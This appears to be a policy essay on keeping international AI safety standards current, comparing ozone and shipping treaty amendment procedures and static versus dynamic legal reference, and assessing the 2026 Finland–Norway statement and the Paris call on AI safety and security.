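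The speed of AI progress makes the delay look much worse. Some recent estimates suggest that the length of task a leading model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double twelve times in four years, a 4,096-fold increase. If models could do one-hour tasks when the drafting began, they could do 4,096-hour tasks when it ended, which is about two years of full-time work for a person. A committee that designed its tests around the earlier models would publish them when leading models were very different.

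This is an illustration of the problem, not a forecast. METR's longer series, which starts in 2019, gives a doubling time of about seven months, which would multiply the length by about 116 over the same four years. Progress could also slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or money, or speed up if AI helps design its successors. The measurements come largely from software tasks with clear answers, so they may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also has few tasks long enough to test the best models. A model that can work for twice as long won't necessarily do twice as much harm.

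Even at the slower rate, a four-year procedure would be too slow for some rules, though not all. A containment rule would make as much sense for a model that works for a year as for one that works for an hour, but a list of hacking tasks that a model must fail before release could be useless within months. Governments could therefore put a standard's lasting duties in law and its tests in a document that a regulator can change quickly.

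### Procedures that avoid a new treaty

International bodies have found ways to update technical rules without asking every parliament to ratify each change. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer distinguishes between tightening the limits on a chemical it already covers and adding a new one.

Expert panels review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Any member government can then propose an adjustment to the limits, and the secretariat must circulate it at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If governments try but fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The change binds every member, normally six months after the official notification.

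This has worked quickly by the standards of diplomacy. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and aerosols, by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries up to 1996. Adding a chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments agreed in 2016 to add HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases, and the United States ratified the change in 2022.

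An AI treaty could copy this division. It would list the dangers it covered, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Governments could adjust the thresholds for each danger by vote, but they would have to ratify any addition to the list. That would protect countries from a body that keeps widening its own powers, but it would be a serious weakness if the next danger was not on the list.

American law already provides for the ozone adjustments. In 1990 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own schedule for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals if the protocol's schedule became stricter. The agency still had to write an American rule, which an American court could enforce. Congress could give an agency the same instruction about AI thresholds, which would avoid most of the constitutional problems that arise when an international body changes American law directly.

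The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which silence counts as consent. Under the older version of its main safety treaty, two-thirds of the member governments had to expressly accept an amendment. Several amendments from the late 1960s still had too few acceptances when governments replaced the treaty in 1974.

Under the 1974 version, an amendment to most of the technical rules instead takes effect unless enough governments object. A two-thirds majority of the treaty members voting in an IMO committee can adopt the amendment. Governments then have a fixed period to object, normally two years and never less than one. The amendment fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after that period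 ends, for all members except those that objected.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to write security rules for ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002, and the rules took effect in July 2004.

Both procedures are still slow for AI. An ozone adjustment takes about a year from proposal to effect, enough time for three doublings at the four-month rate, or an eightfold increase. An IMO amendment takes at least two years, including the notice period before the vote, which is enough time for at least a 64-fold increase. These procedures could work for thresholds and basic duties, but not for a list of test tasks.

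An AI treaty would also need to adapt the tonnage rule carefully. It exists because a shipping rule is of little use if the countries with most of the ships reject it. Suppose an AI treaty let countries block a change if together they had produced at least half of the previous year's notable models. On the UN Panel's figures for 2025, the United States produced 59 of 107 (55%), so it could have blocked every change alone. If the treaty counted only countries, the United States and China together could not have blocked anything, and might not have joined.

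Tacit acceptance is also weak evidence that a government agrees, since a small country may stay silent because none of its officials had time to read the amendment. And the procedure only speeds up what happens after adoption. In October 2025 IMO members were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which would have taken effect by tacit acceptance. The United States threatened countries that supported it with penalties such as visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

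### Which version the law refers to

A country that joined no treaty could still update its rules quickly if its law referred to the latest version of a standard (dynamic reference) rather than a fixed version (static reference). A government could also combine the two by letting a new version take effect unless its regulator objects, which amounts to tacit acceptance within one country.

| What the law requires | When a revision takes effect | What the country gives up |
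|---|---|---|
| Version 3 of the standard (static) | When a legislature or regulator names version 4 | Speed |
| Version 3, and each later version unless the regulator objects within 30 days | After 30 days | Some control, especially if the regulator has too few staff to read the revision |
| The current version (dynamic) | At once | Any decision on the individual revision |

Static reference can leave old rules in force for decades. In 1971 the American workplace regulator required forklift trucks to meet a 1969 industry standard, and it did not propose updating the reference until 2022. This was mostly a nuisance because forklifts changed slowly, but a test of AI hacking ability from two or three model generations ago would offer little protection.

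Dynamic reference solves this, but it also puts the body's mistakes into effect immediately. Suppose the body revised its containment test on 1 March because agents had learned to get past a common network filter. Under dynamic reference, the new test would apply that day. If it wrongly failed half of all secure set-ups, laboratories in every participating country would have to stop work that day. Under the 30-day version, a regulator could try the test on a few systems first and object.

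A country that accepts revisions automatically also accepts those that weaken the rules, as the accounting board's hurried change did in 2008. Legislators could guard against this by letting only stricter revisions take effect automatically and voting on looser ones, as Congress in effect did for ozone.

It would be hard to tell whether a revision tightened or loosened a rule. If the old rule restricted models that completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the new one lowered the threshold to 50% but used harder tasks, nobody could say which was stricter without running both tests on the same models. The body could do this before publishing each revision, at little extra cost.

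The 30-day version looks like the best of the three for tests. It is fast enough, it leaves a public official responsible, and it resembles the telephone-subsidy system that the US Supreme Court upheld in 2025. Basic duties, such as keeping test systems isolated, change less often, so static reference would be enough for them. A decision about how much risk to accept should also wait for a vote, however long that takes.

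### What governments have said they want

Governments showed more interest in common AI standards in late 2026 than ever before, at least in declarations. On 21 September Finland and Norway launched their statement on human control of AI, reproduced in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The statement asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution", the proposal Guterres highlighted.

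The original signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain reports of 22 countries. A day later, the Dutch government published a list of 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa signed at the launch, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not.

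The statement commits nobody to much. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out, the statement creates no agency or testing regime and does not specify the capability thresholds at which governments would act. It calls for mandatory testing, but governments would have to pass laws to require it.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the signatories are wrong to focus on a global agreement. He told reporters that it would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against computer attacks, and punishing violations with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

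A government can prosecute a break-in under existing law without a scientific body. But such laws mostly apply after the damage is done, and a prosecutor who had to prove that a developer was careless would find it easier with a recognised standard of care. Governments can enforce existing law while new standards are being written.

### The Paris call

A second declaration followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of governments, developers and researchers. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), they committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by "common technical standards". They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. If they do, outsiders could make a badly needed comparison of how two laboratories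 scored the same model.

The lists of signatories do not match. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued the same day, lists six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following morning, lists nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. According to an Élysée statement quoted in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), executives from seven companies attended. The call was open to new signatories, so some differences are to be expected. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both lists.

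According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed the call. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Every other government that the Élysée said was represented had signed by the next day. Germany, Spain and Singapore, which had supported the September statement, may therefore be missing from the signatories only because they were not at the meeting.

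The second commitment matters most for delegation, because in it the signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A British or French authority could therefore write its own standard, or recognise one written by an independent scientific body or by SAFA. The wording leaves the decision to each government, as the ICRP's system does, so governments can choose differently. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

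The developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company could reasonably claim it already complies. Their promise to be able to shut models down is firmer. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, and if a government gave inspectors the right to enter, they could check it with an unannounced drill.

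No government has yet said that it will adopt the standards. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris call lacks a means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. According to Libnanews, the Élysée's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. The White House Accord has the same weaknesses, although the Paris call at least gives national authorities a role.

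At least 24 countries have signed one declaration or the other. This is good evidence that many governments would like a common standard, but weak evidence that they would enforce one against a company they depended on. Few of them host a frontier developer, so most have little to lose at home from a strict rule. But to enforce it, they would have to threaten to deny companies access to their markets, and the largest American companies might refuse to comply because they doubted the threat would be carried out.

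The companies' position is a little more encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in Paris to comply with standards that national authorities recognise, though their own government had not signed. Stan reports that OpenAI has also asked Washington to lead a global effort on standards for self-improving AI systems. If American developers wanted one standard in place of several, they might persuade an administration that would never accept the idea from the UN, though they would presumably also want a standard acceptable to them.

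### The first adoption

If a government made an outside body's AI standard a condition of a licence, a data-centre permit or a public contract, it would show a willingness to delegate some of this work that declarations cannot show. Contracts would probably be quickest, because a ministry can often change its purchasing terms without new legislation. Britain, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not passed the body's containment test.

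Adoption of the second version would be more informative than adoption of the first. Suppose the British contract named a test in March 2027 and the body revised it that September. If new contracts used the revised test by the end of the year, the arrangement would be keeping up reasonably well. If they still named the old one in 2029, Britain would have adopted a standard without a way of keeping it current, and developers would be preparing for a test that no longer suited their models.

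How much a government gives up by adopting a standard would also matter. It gives up little if every developer already meets the standard, or if the standard hurts only foreign companies. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, and both governments signed the Paris call. If either enforced an outside body's standard even when doing so delayed a model from its own national champion, other governments would have good reason to believe that the commitment was real.
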